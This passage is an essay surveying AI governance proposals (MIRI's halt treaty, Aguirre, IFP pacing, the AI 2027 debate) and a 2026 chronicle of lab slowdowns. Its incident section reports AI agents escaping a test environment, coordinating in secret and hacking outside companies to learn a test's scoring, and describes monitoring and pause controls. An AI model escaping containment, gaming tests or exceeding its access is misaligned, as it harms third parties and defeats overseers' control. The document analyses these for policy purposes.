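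Their examples are all visible failures, such as a crash or a missed diagnosis, whereas gradual disempowerment involves products that work. Once an AI system makes fewer mistakes than its human supervisors, most of the commercial reason for keeping them disappears, and the examples are little help in predicting what would happen next.

Evidence that the UK government collected for its scenarios supports both sides. Only about a quarter of British firms used AI in 2026, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees used it. In one experiment, 90% of people preferred advice that they believed came from a human expert, even when they rated the AI's advice more highly. But the UK's AI Security Institute examined more than 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI systems to outside tools, and found that new ones in finance increasingly let AI transfer assets and trade by itself, instead of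 only reading and analysing data. That trend covers only the eight months to July 2025, and the interfaces show what AI could do, not how often people let it. Still, it is the kind of drift that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and it is happening in an industry where errors are expensive.

### The exchange with the AI Futures Project

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (AI Futures Project, 2025), a reply by members of the *AI 2027* team, argues that the boldest users of a technology determine how quickly it spreads, and that Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious. Hospitals may be slow to buy a sepsis detector, but in one study the reply cites, 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without involving their institutions. Such surveys count the people who use AI but don't show how much they let it decide. Narayanan and Kapoor had made a similar point about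 earlier figures, noting that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for at most 3.5% of all working hours.

The reply is stronger on whose adoption of AI matters. In *AI 2027* the important users are AI companies, the government and the armed forces. AI companies are lightly regulated, know how to use their own models and can put a new one to work immediately. If AI research speeds up inside a few companies, a hospital's caution does nothing to slow it. Narayanan and Kapoor mostly describe growing caution about *using* AI, which could coexist with a race to develop it.

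Narayanan and Kapoor also expect the automation of AI research to increase gradually, with no single moment when AI begins to improve itself. The AI Futures Project agrees that there will be no sudden jump, but replies that the slope of Everest is continuous too, and nobody would want to ski down it. The absence of a jump doesn't settle whether one decision could be decisive, because fast enough drift would look much like a fork to the people living through it. Suppose a government needs 18 months to notice a problem and respond. If the problem doubles every ten years, it will have grown by about 11% in that time, and the government can try again if its first response fails. If it doubles every six months, it will be eight times as large, and the first response may be the only one that counts.

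In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor discussed in September 2025 why a "middle ground" with *AI 2027* is hard to find. Two months later, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025), written with three *AI 2027* authors and published in Asterisk, listed points on which the two sides agree. Both think AI will behave broadly like a normal technology until it can do virtually everything the best people can do, only faster and cheaper. Both also accept that such a system would not be a normal technology if it arrived within a decade. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt it will arrive that soon, because they think building it requires slow learning from the real world.

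One shared forecast has already failed. The two teams expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, but in 2026 AI systems proved several famous conjectures in mathematics. This only slightly weakens the argument about slow adoption, since mathematical proofs don't show that businesses will adopt AI quickly. AI's effect on AI research is a more serious test of the argument. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI comes to improve itself, and the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic is some evidence in that direction.

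The teams agree on several measures that make sense on either view. They want developers to disclose their safety precautions, independent auditors to examine AI systems during and after training, and governments to hire people who understand the technology. They would keep current AI away from critical systems, and they regard a secret intelligence explosion as dangerous. They also propose developing measurements that would show early which of their two futures is arriving. But they consider the spread of AI through the economy "generally good", which is hard to reconcile with *Gradual Disempowerment*, where people lose their influence through that spread.

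### Who should act, and when?

The UK government leaves both questions to the users of its scenarios and offers exercises for answering them. Officials can choose the future they want and work backwards from it, test a policy against all five scenarios, or ask how an unexpected shock would change them. The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the set by keeping the three scenarios with more advanced AI, taking AI's progress as given, and asking how the health system should use and govern AI. That is reasonable for a health department, which can do little about the pace of AI, but if every department does the same, none of them will consider whether to change that pace.

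Narayanan and Kapoor give a clearer answer. They think each industry's regulator should act when problems appear in that industry. A reviewer for the law journal Jotwell takes them to mean that new laws against catastrophic AI would be premature, because lawmakers would aim at the wrong targets. But they don't favour simply waiting, since they agree with the *AI 2027* team on disclosure and auditing requirements that could begin now. Their approach leaves nobody responsible for harms that don't belong to a particular industry, such as a general loss of influence over government.

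Kulveit and colleagues have the most trouble answering the question. They recommend measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's role in important decisions, strengthening democratic institutions, and studying how to keep a whole society aligned with human interests. They expect the limits to be mostly stopgaps that companies will try to evade and that will work poorly unless many countries adopt them. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. They ask almost everyone to act, which makes it easy for each reader to leave the work to others.

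Governments could create some of the missing decision points by tying them to measurements. A parliament might commit now to reviewing AI policy if labour's share of national income, which has stayed near 60% in the United States for over a century, fell below 55%. This resembles Vitalik Buterin's proposal to agree in advance on events that would justify a slowdown. The choice of indicator would matter a great deal, because wages could rise for years while people lost influence. The timing would matter too, because a parliament that waited until labour's share was already falling might by then depend on taxes from the companies it was supposed to restrain.

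## Advocacy groups: choose before a threshold is crossed

Groups that want to halt frontier AI place the choice between racing and slowing down before anyone has built a dangerous system. They think it could be fatal for a parliament to wait for a measurement, such as labour's share of income, to change before it decides. They also don't want governments to wait for an accident to persuade them.

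The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Max Harms works, has developed this position in the most detail. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes four ways the world could respond to advanced AI and lists about 400 research questions on them. Six months later, Barnett and Scher's team drafted the treaty it would like governments to sign.

### Four scenarios and the routes between them

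In Off Switch and Halt, the scenario Barnett and Scher favour, countries build the equipment, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, and later use them. In US National Project, the American government races to superintelligence in order to control AI development worldwide. Light-Touch resembles the present, in which companies are in charge and the government interferes little. In Threat of Sabotage, the United States and China hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead.

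The table gives the authors' ratings of four risks. "Lock-in" means that bad values or an authoritarian government become permanent.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

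These ratings follow mainly from how Barnett and Scher define the scenarios, so the first row describes a halt that countries have managed to set up. They list "difficult to implement" among the drawbacks of a halt, but its risk ratings don't reflect that difficulty. Lifland's figures for the plans in *AI 2040* are estimates of what happens when a government *attempts* each plan, which is a harder test.

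*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* considers its Light-Touch scenario, in which governments mostly leave AI companies alone, unlikely to last, because no government would keep doing so once the companies' systems could design new weapons. The scenario could give way to a national project, or companies cautious enough to notice that alignment was hard could campaign for an off switch for AI development.

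A national project could also change direction if its leaders recognised the danger. They might have only a few projects to shut down by then, but they would have to give up power they had just acquired.

Threat of Sabotage could become a halt almost by accident. The threats work only if each country can see what the other is building and stop the other before it gains a decisive advantage. To make that more reliable, the two countries might let each other monitor their data centres and dismantle some of them, which would give them most of what an off switch requires. Conversely, if one country caught the other cheating on an AI agreement, both might go back to threats.

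A halt is therefore reachable from every other scenario in Barnett and Scher's diagram, but the diagram assumes that the world avoids catastrophe at every step. They want to choose a halt now rather than later because they doubt that people would survive the scenarios in between.

The off switch also involves two decisions, one to build it and one to use it. Since there is too little support for a halt, Barnett and Scher mainly ask governments to "preserve the option to halt". The switch could have several settings, starting with one that works only inside the United States. An emergency, such as an AI escaping from its developer, might prompt governments to use it. But people would have to survive the emergency and learn the right lesson from it, instead of fixing one fault and carrying on. Barnett and Scher also observe that some people are not convinced by evidence of danger that convinces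 others. They would rather governments stopped before an emergency.

### The draft treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt much like Plan S in *AI 2040*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that tries to bring in every other country. The two would be the first members of its Executive Council, which would have to agree unanimously to amend the treaty.

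| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than $10^{24}$ operations | Banned |
| Training a new model with $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ operations | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Training a new model with fewer than $10^{22}$ operations | Allowed |
| Adding more than $10^{23}$ operations of training to a model older than the treaty | Banned |
| Keeping a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in monitored facilities |
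| Research towards more capable general AI, or research that would defeat the monitoring | Banned |
| Using existing models | Allowed |

The treaty's main limit would have banned new models on the scale of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025 that took about $4\times10^{24}$ operations to train.

To check compliance, intelligence agencies and police would use sales records, electricity consumption and whistleblowers to look for existing chips. The coalition would track new chips from the factory. Inspectors inside data centres would confirm that the chips were running existing models and not training new ones, until engineers developed tamper-resistant devices to do some of this work.

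A cluster at the 16-chip limit, built from H100s, can perform about $1.6\times10^{16}$ operations a second. Running at full speed, it would take two years to reach the main limit of $10^{24}$ operations and about a week to reach $10^{22}$. Someone with half a million dollars of hidden chips would therefore find it hard to break the ban but easy to avoid the approval process.

The research ban is more controversial and harder to enforce. Scher and colleagues consider it necessary because better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given level of capability, by a factor of about three each year on past trends. After five years at that rate, a developer could match today's results with $3^5=243$ times less computing power, and inspectors would have to monitor much smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills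 to do the banned research, few enough for governments to interview them and encourage whistleblowers. This seems feasible for people who work openly at known companies, but it would be much harder in a secret state laboratory.

If a country broke the rules, the others could impose sanctions, then sabotage its data centres, and as a last resort attack them. The precedents cited include strikes on Iran and Iraq, neither of which had nuclear weapons. Attacking China or the United States would be very different because both have them, and these are the two countries the treaty most needs to restrain.

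A country that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice and, during that year, give up or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. A government leaving to race would have little reason to comply. The paper acknowledges that North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and kept its weapons programme despite sanctions. It mentions stronger safeguards, such as switches that let each power permanently disable the other's chips, but the draft does not include them.

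Because governments won't sign such a treaty yet, MIRI proposes to build up to it in stages, starting with transparency and measures to build trust. It asks different things of different people:

- Governments would find out where AI chips and data centres are, including secret ones, trace smuggling routes, and agree on security standards for hardware.
- Officials with access to diplomatic back channels would plan how to respond to a violation.
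- AI companies would protect their models and algorithms from theft, and tell the government and the public about safety problems.
- Researchers outside government would work out a detailed design for the off switch and build harmless demonstrations of dangerous capabilities.

Most of this would be useful even if nobody ever signed the treaty.

### Who would close the gates?

*The choice before us* is the last chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, a 2025 essay by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit. Aguirre describes the belief that superintelligence is inevitable as "a choice masquerading as fate". He wants hard global limits that keep general AI at roughly human level, which he calls closing the "Gates".

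Aguirre would start by capping the training of any model at $10^{27}$ operations, a thousand times MIRI's limit. No model had reached that level when he proposed it, so developers could have continued training under his cap for a while, whereas MIRI's limit would have stopped them at once. He would also limit how fast an AI system runs to about the computing speed of 100,000 H100s.

Aguirre spreads the decision over more people than MIRI does. The American and Chinese governments would each have to conclude that superintelligence is uncontrollable, and then agree on limits. Meanwhile, legislators in any country could make developers liable for harm from AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous, even if nobody proved negligence. Judges could order dangerous projects to stop, and regulators would license the rest. Aguirre puts liability first because regulation is slow. The EU's AI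 Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to law in force.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI, is more centralised than Aguirre's. It would put all frontier development under a single international body and rely on outright bans, whereas Aguirre's restrictions tighten as systems become more dangerous. Aguirre would support this plan too, but thinks it needs even more political will than his does.

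All three plans require a choice before superintelligence exists, but they differ in how many governments must act together. Under Aguirre's plan, a single legislature could pass a liability law now, and the law would have some effect even if no other country followed. MIRI's treaty would do little until the United States and China both sign, and *A Narrow Path* depends on many governments handing control of frontier AI to one institution.

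None of them relies on a warning event, though they might need one in practice. Aguirre expects most people to want a halt only after intense campaigning or a fairly serious AI disaster, and he hopes it will be the campaigning.

### Is a late choice unsafe?

Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when AI will acquire a dangerous capability, so governments should stop well short of where they think the danger lies. If they overshoot, and somebody trains a model that is dangerous merely to run, limiting training is no longer enough. Governments would also have to control what people do with existing models, which is far more intrusive. Aguirre adds that a company that has spent heavily on a system will be under enormous pressure to use it, and that others may steal it. Delay also lets chips spread and gives governments more time to build secret data centres.

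The other half of the argument is that verification takes time to build. Suppose that dangerous AI is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next five years and that verification takes two years to prepare, the upper end of Scott Alexander's estimate for Plan A. The chance that verification will be ready first is 60% if work starts today and 40% if it starts a year from now. The five-year window is invented, but delay would lower the chance under any similar assumption.

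This second point is a good reason to start building early, but it doesn't show that anyone should stop training models early, so people who oppose a halt can accept it. The case for stopping early depends on the claim that the threshold is invisible. That claim seems broadly right, since developers have often discovered what a model could do only after training it.

But the same ignorance would make it hard to know when to end a halt. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once alignment researchers have a years-long record of success and experts agree that their methods work. Somebody would still have to predict how a system that nobody had built would behave, but a halt would let them do so without a rival two months behind them.

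The chance to act early may also be passing. MIRI's draft treaty aims to stop progress before AI can automate AI research, and MIRI thought it would work if governments adopted it in November 2025. METR found that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's research by the following autumn. The treaty leaves existing models in use, so signing it now would leave much stronger models running than signing it in November 2025 would have. It might already need the controls on running models that it was meant to avoid.

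### Cost, support and duration

Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, America would give up its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. Governments could also abuse the power to track chips and researchers. They reply that the race carries a worse risk of abuse, since it could leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence.

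They think that even a 10% chance of extinction is enough to justify the treaty. That follows only if the treaty would remove a good part of the risk, so the doubts about enforcement apply here too. A halt would also do permanent harm to anyone who died of a disease that AI would otherwise have cured in time. This weakens the argument supporters can make that a halt's benefits last forever while its harms are only a delay.

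Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, object that AI might prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic or a nuclear war. Halting AI development could then lead to unlimited losses, as could continuing it, so the risk of extinction alone wouldn't settle the matter. They also doubt that a halt in democracies would lower the risk if authoritarian states carried on. MIRI largely agrees on this point, which is why it wants a global treaty. It estimates that a pause by the US alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

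The objection MIRI concedes most readily is that its proposals lack political support. Winter and Bullock wrote in April 2026 that neither a treaty against frontier AI nor a moratorium on building data centres had a realistic chance of becoming law soon. The forecast about data centres soon looked out of date. By August, New York had paused permits for the largest new ones and fourteen states were considering moratoria, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. A ban on superintelligence also has some support. Scher and colleagues note in the 2026 version of their paper that tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for such a ban until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be safe and the public strongly supported building it. But people who oppose a data centre near their homes do not necessarily support a treaty that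 permits air strikes, and their anger may lead to construction bans that do little about the most dangerous research.

Another problem is that MIRI's treaty has no end date and might have to last for decades. If it had the 5% annual chance of collapse imagined earlier for Plan A's deal, it would have a 21% chance of lasting 30 years. The chips would still exist, so a country that broke away could start racing quickly. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might give other countries a decade or more of warning, but MIRI chose a milder treaty in the hope that governments would accept it.

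They admit that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they would still prepare for a long one because governments can end it early if alignment turns out to be easy. Ending it early might be difficult in practice. The Executive Council has to be unanimous, so either America or China could keep the main restrictions in place after the other had decided they were unnecessary. This rule prevents one impatient government from ending the halt, but it also makes mistakes hard to correct.

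### Prepare now, decide later

Winter and Bullock want governments to avoid heavy regulation for now and to spend almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. They argue that AI as important as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, and that nobody knows which dangers it will bring. Governments will have to get involved at some point, but hiring experts and setting up secure ways to test models takes years. They therefore recommend confidential reports from companies to the government, audits, whistleblower protections, better security against theft, and a reserve corps of private experts officials could call on in an emergency.

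They distrust early rules because technology changes and rules are hard to update. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, DeepSeek apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying R1. MIRI's limits could become outdated in the same way, although the draft lets a technical body update its definitions unless the Executive Council objects.

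Winter and Bullock leave out any large expansion of emergency powers because a government could use them against its critics or companies it disliked. This fear is reasonable, but without those powers, officials might learn about a danger in time and still need a new law to stop it. Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023, by Winter and Bullock's own count.

IFP published 23 recommendations in August 2026, after AI company employees appealed for a way to slow down. It interprets "pacing" as a conditional plan. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, would write guidelines with thresholds for which kinds of automated AI research are too risky. If a company crossed one of these thresholds, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power into safety research, defences against misuse, or serving customers. AI could still improve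 much faster than it does today. IFP wants society to give up as little as possible by slowing down, since better AI could bring economic growth and new medicines.

The recommendations fall into seven groups:

1. Companies disclose more about how they automate research, and Congress requires them to report on risks and incidents.
2. CAISI gets at least $84 million a year, and intelligence agencies pay closer attention to foreign AI.
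3. CAISI writes the risk guidelines.
4. Government and industry develop verification technology together.
5. The government strengthens defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases.
6. The United States extends its lead, through tighter export controls, better security, and more electricity and data centres.
7. American officials discuss guidelines and verification with China and other countries.

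The fourth group would do most to make a slowdown possible. Even by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people in the world work on AI verification. IFP proposes a consortium to give them hardware to experiment on and to build a data centre where the chips' activity can be verified. It would also run a contest in which teams sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating without getting caught. Like the AI Futures Project, IFP warns that an agreement made without verification technology might mean shutting down data centres, so that pacing AI development could become "a euphemism for pausing it".

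The sixth group could help either racing or slowing down. IFP estimates that the American lead over China is about eight months and could exceed two years in the best case. A longer lead would allow a longer slowdown at home, but it would also make racing more tempting for a president who wanted to win, and might make China less willing to trust American inspectors. Barnett and Scher point out that much of the work needed for a national project would also help a halt, and vice versa.

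### What would be ready on the day

The table compares what each plan would have in place when someone had to make the main decision, assuming its early steps had gone well.

| Plan | When the decision comes | What would be ready | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Scher's off switch | When leaders accept that AI is too dangerous, ideally before an emergency | Chip monitoring, legal powers, a chain of command and emergency plans | Agreement on when to use it |
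| Scher and colleagues' treaty | As soon as America and China are willing | A draft text, a map of the world's chips and basic inspections | Devices that can replace inspectors |
| Keep the Future Human | Before AI passes human level | Liability laws, records of computing power and chips that can enforce a cap | An agreement between America and China |
| Winter and Bullock's preparations | When evidence shows that regulation is needed | Expert staff, company reports, audits and secure models | Legal power to stop a project, and any means of checking on China |
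| IFP's pacing | When automated research crosses a risk threshold | Guidelines, tested verification technology, stronger defences and a longer lead | A commitment to act on the guidelines |

Barnett and Scher reach different conclusions from Winter and Bullock, but all four want governments to build capacity before they need it. Winter and Bullock say supporters of a ban should back these preparations too. IFP and MIRI both want to track chips and fund verification.

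MIRI and IFP disagree about what should happen while officials decide. Under MIRI's treaty, large training runs stay banned until the Executive Council agrees to allow them. Under IFP's plan, they continue until the government agrees to intervene, and crossing a threshold only obliges it to consider intervening. IFP asks how long policymakers would have to decide but doesn't answer. In the worst case it describes, AI makes a major jump in ability every week or even every day, so a government that needed a month to interpret its test results would be several jumps behind. Congress could reduce this problem by passing a law now that automatically triggers a short pause when a threshold is crossed, giving officials time to decide. The law wouldn't help if the tests failed to detect the crossing, which is the possibility that worries MIRI most.

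## 2026: incidents, appeals and partial slowdowns

For months before July 2026, OpenAI trained AI models that had access to what was in effect a shared message board. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, OpenAI noticed only after its models had broken into another company's systems. This was a mild version of what worries MIRI, since the agents had been cooperating in a way that nobody intended and no test had caught.

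The break-in is the closest real counterpart to the warning events in the scenarios, and both OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their work in the following months. But people in the industry had begun asking for a way to slow down before the break-in, and Dario Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's delay in November.

### Before the break-in

Axios traces the pressure for government action to 7 April, when Anthropic disclosed what its unreleased model Claude Mythos could do. The model had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. This alarmed the Trump administration so much that it began to control the release of new models. Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI* that in June the administration took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's as well. These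 restrictions slowed sales, but a company can keep improving a model it isn't allowed to sell.

On 4 June, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. By then, Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, and Anthropic warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without much human oversight. The appeal came almost seven weeks before OpenAI told anyone about the break-in.

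### The attack on Hugging Face

On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two companies, Hugging Face (a platform where developers share AI models) and Modal Labs. The agents were taking a cybersecurity test and trying to raise their score.

METR published its findings in August as *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated communicated on the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

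Amodei describes the agents as behaving like a fanatically devoted collective, with some sacrificing themselves for the group's success. He accepts that nobody was hurt and that the damage was small, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

A strong response should have been easier than in *AI 2027*, where the evidence is circumstantial and comes from a leak, because OpenAI's agents had attacked other companies and OpenAI announced it. People could still disagree about what the attack meant. Amodei thought the attack would be easy to dismiss as one company's failure and urged every frontier developer to act as if it had happened to them. He said similar but less severe incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

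### The employees' letter

A week after the disclosure, on 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Each company and country is under heavy pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for slowing down together don't exist. The employees therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

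The letter's signatories wanted tools for slowing down in case it ever becomes necessary, but were not asking anyone to slow down yet, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, but expected that the world might need to pace AI only "at some point in the future", according to Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. Some signatories went further. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the coming intelligence explosion to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and said that survival depended on coordinating to slow the race. Another signatory warned that a badly designed system for pacing could make things worse.

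Reports of the number of signatures vary because the list kept growing. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy from the first day, when the list had 1,134 signatures, 867 of them with names. Nolan counted more than 1,200 the next day. The programmer Simon Willison gave 1,324 at the start of August, and the total later reached 1,386. More than four fifths of those signatures were already there on the day of publication, so the organisers must have started collecting them earlier, perhaps before OpenAI's disclosure. The statement doesn't mention the break-in.

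Employees who signed also faced financial pressure against a slowdown. Roughly 40% of the American stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios. A slowdown that investors took seriously would hurt many people who have never thought about superintelligence.

The letter produced detailed proposals quickly, including AI Futures Project's four domestic measures and IFP's 23 recommendations.

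### What OpenAI slowed

OpenAI had already restricted some of its research. Immediately after the break-in, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a limited, more secure way to execute code, then reviewed its experiments one at a time to decide which could resume. The company gave this account in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026.

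By then OpenAI had a separate reason for caution. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. A critical model can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI pointed out that Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. The company's safety rules, its Preparedness Framework, required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). This part of the slowdown came from a test result and a rule that OpenAI had written beforehand, which is similar to how IFP would like the government to use its thresholds.

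In the August statement, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the second stage of training, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many experiments with Astra. OpenAI gave safety research priority access to its new, more secure systems. It attributed these measures to the break-in, the Astra results and rapid progress in its internal research. The headline of ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) mentions only the attack.

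The less newsworthy changes may last longer. Detectors now inspect the internal activity of OpenAI's stronger models during training or tests with tools, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, so whoever is on duty decides whether to pause each experiment.

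The monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. If OpenAI had a fixed number of chips for both, it would get through about 17% less of that work ($1-1/1.2$). It will probably buy more chips instead, which adds a small, continuing expense to going fast and doesn't require another board vote.

In September one of OpenAI's research models exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of those models on 23 October, after barring internet access during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. The September incident was far less serious than July's, in which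 hundreds of agents attacked other companies, but OpenAI still paused training. Perhaps July had made its staff more cautious, or perhaps their new procedures left them less choice.

### What governments did

Officials met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies at the White House on 4 August to clear up confusion about the rules for frontier models. The rules stayed private, which annoyed smaller developers, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*.

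During a state visit in September, the United States and China set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, though the hotline doesn't itself limit AI development. In CFG's Diplomacy scenario, a similar hotline is set up more than a year later, after the breach.

The White House also issued an Accord on Super Intelligence, which recommends steps similar to Amodei's earlier proposal for embedded evaluators. These are outside assessors who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic has started working with some. They could make it possible to check whether a company has really slowed down, which is currently hard for outsiders to do.

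Lawmakers proposed an AI Kill Switch Act, and Senator Bernie Sanders threatened action in the Senate, according to the headline of TechSpot's *OpenAI slows AI development after rogue agents raise alarms* (2026). But *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation had largely stalled by 30 November. President Trump had dismissed calls for regulation, and Republicans in Congress had mostly followed him. The Democrats won both chambers in the midterm elections and take control in January. Their leaders want a bill, though the White House may oppose it.

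Other authorities turned to the courts and existing law. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. On 4 December Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

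Of the responses, California's suit best fits the model of the race in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, because it could change the payoffs. A large award against OpenAI would make any future break-in more expensive for every developer, but nobody knows yet whether California will win one. The federal government's most forceful step, the twenty-day withdrawal of Anthropic's models, came before the break-in.

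### Anthropic's delay

Amodei published his first essay on pacing on Saturday 12 September. By that night the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed with him, according to Parekh. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, had dissented two days earlier. Agreeing committed the others to little, because the only step Amodei promised to take alone was to let in the embedded evaluators. Coordination among companies would come next, and he warned that some useful forms of it are legally difficult without the government's support.

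He also explained why he had changed his mind about timing. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out attacks, so researchers have a great deal to study. He thought an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well.

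On 30 November he announced what Anthropic would do by itself:

- It had delayed pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It wanted the time to improve its alignment work and the security of the model's weights.
- It would not release new frontier models generally until its filters against misuse had improved.
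- For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research into making later models more capable.

Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from frontier work to projects such as alignment, according to Rojas (2026) in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. Customers could still use its existing models. Research continued too, because the delay applied only to pretraining, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Delays Pretraining for Next Frontier Model Until January* (2026).

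Holding back releases could leave outside researchers with only weaker models to study, as in CFG's Unstable pause. Embedded evaluators would reduce this problem for the few people given access.

### How six weeks become two or three days

In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland thinks this slightly underestimates the effect, but even twice that would be less than a week.

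The delay shrinks because Anthropic's staff and existing models keep looking for better algorithms, and the run that begins in January can use whatever they have found. Anthropic loses the help that the new model would have provided during the six weeks it is late.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how small the effect of a delay can be. Suppose the new model would make research 20% faster than it is today, and Anthropic gets it 42 days late. Anthropic would lose the equivalent of $42\times0.2=8.4$ days of research at today's speed. If research is going three times as fast as today by the time AI is close to being dangerous, Anthropic could then make up the lost work in $8.4/3=2.8$ days.

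By the same reasoning, the estimate of 2 to 3 days would be too low if researchers learn things from large training runs that they can't learn from smaller ones, because a late run would then delay more than the new model. The estimate also covers only the delay to pretraining. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley objected that people were overlooking Anthropic's other sacrifices, such as moving researchers to safety work. Losing 100 people from the teams that advance the frontier could well slow progress by more than a few days.

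The 14-day wait would have more effect than the six-week delay if Anthropic kept to it, because it applies again to each new model. Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock estimate that it would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They add that Amodei's proposals would not provide the extra year or two he hoped for, even with the 60-day wait he wants the law to require. Häggström had compared Amodei to a driver slowing in fog from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, and now thinks he should have said 85 instead of 50.

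Amodei describes six weeks as very substantial in such a close race. He is measuring how far the delay sets Anthropic back, whereas Lifland is measuring how long it keeps danger away. If research continues, the setback is smaller than six weeks suggests, though a rival might still release a better product first. Investors did not seem worried. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) cites Reuters as reporting that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement. One morning's share price is weak evidence against the idea that investors punish any company that slows down.

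### Limits that rivals could share

In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the letter's signatories, proposed a different way to slow down. Companies would adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. A lower loss generally means a stronger model. Each company would promise not to go below a certain loss until people could understand and monitor AI well enough to meet a stated milestone, and then a new limit would apply. The proposal resembles the rising ceiling on capabilities in *AI 2040*, except that companies could adopt it one by one without waiting for a treaty.

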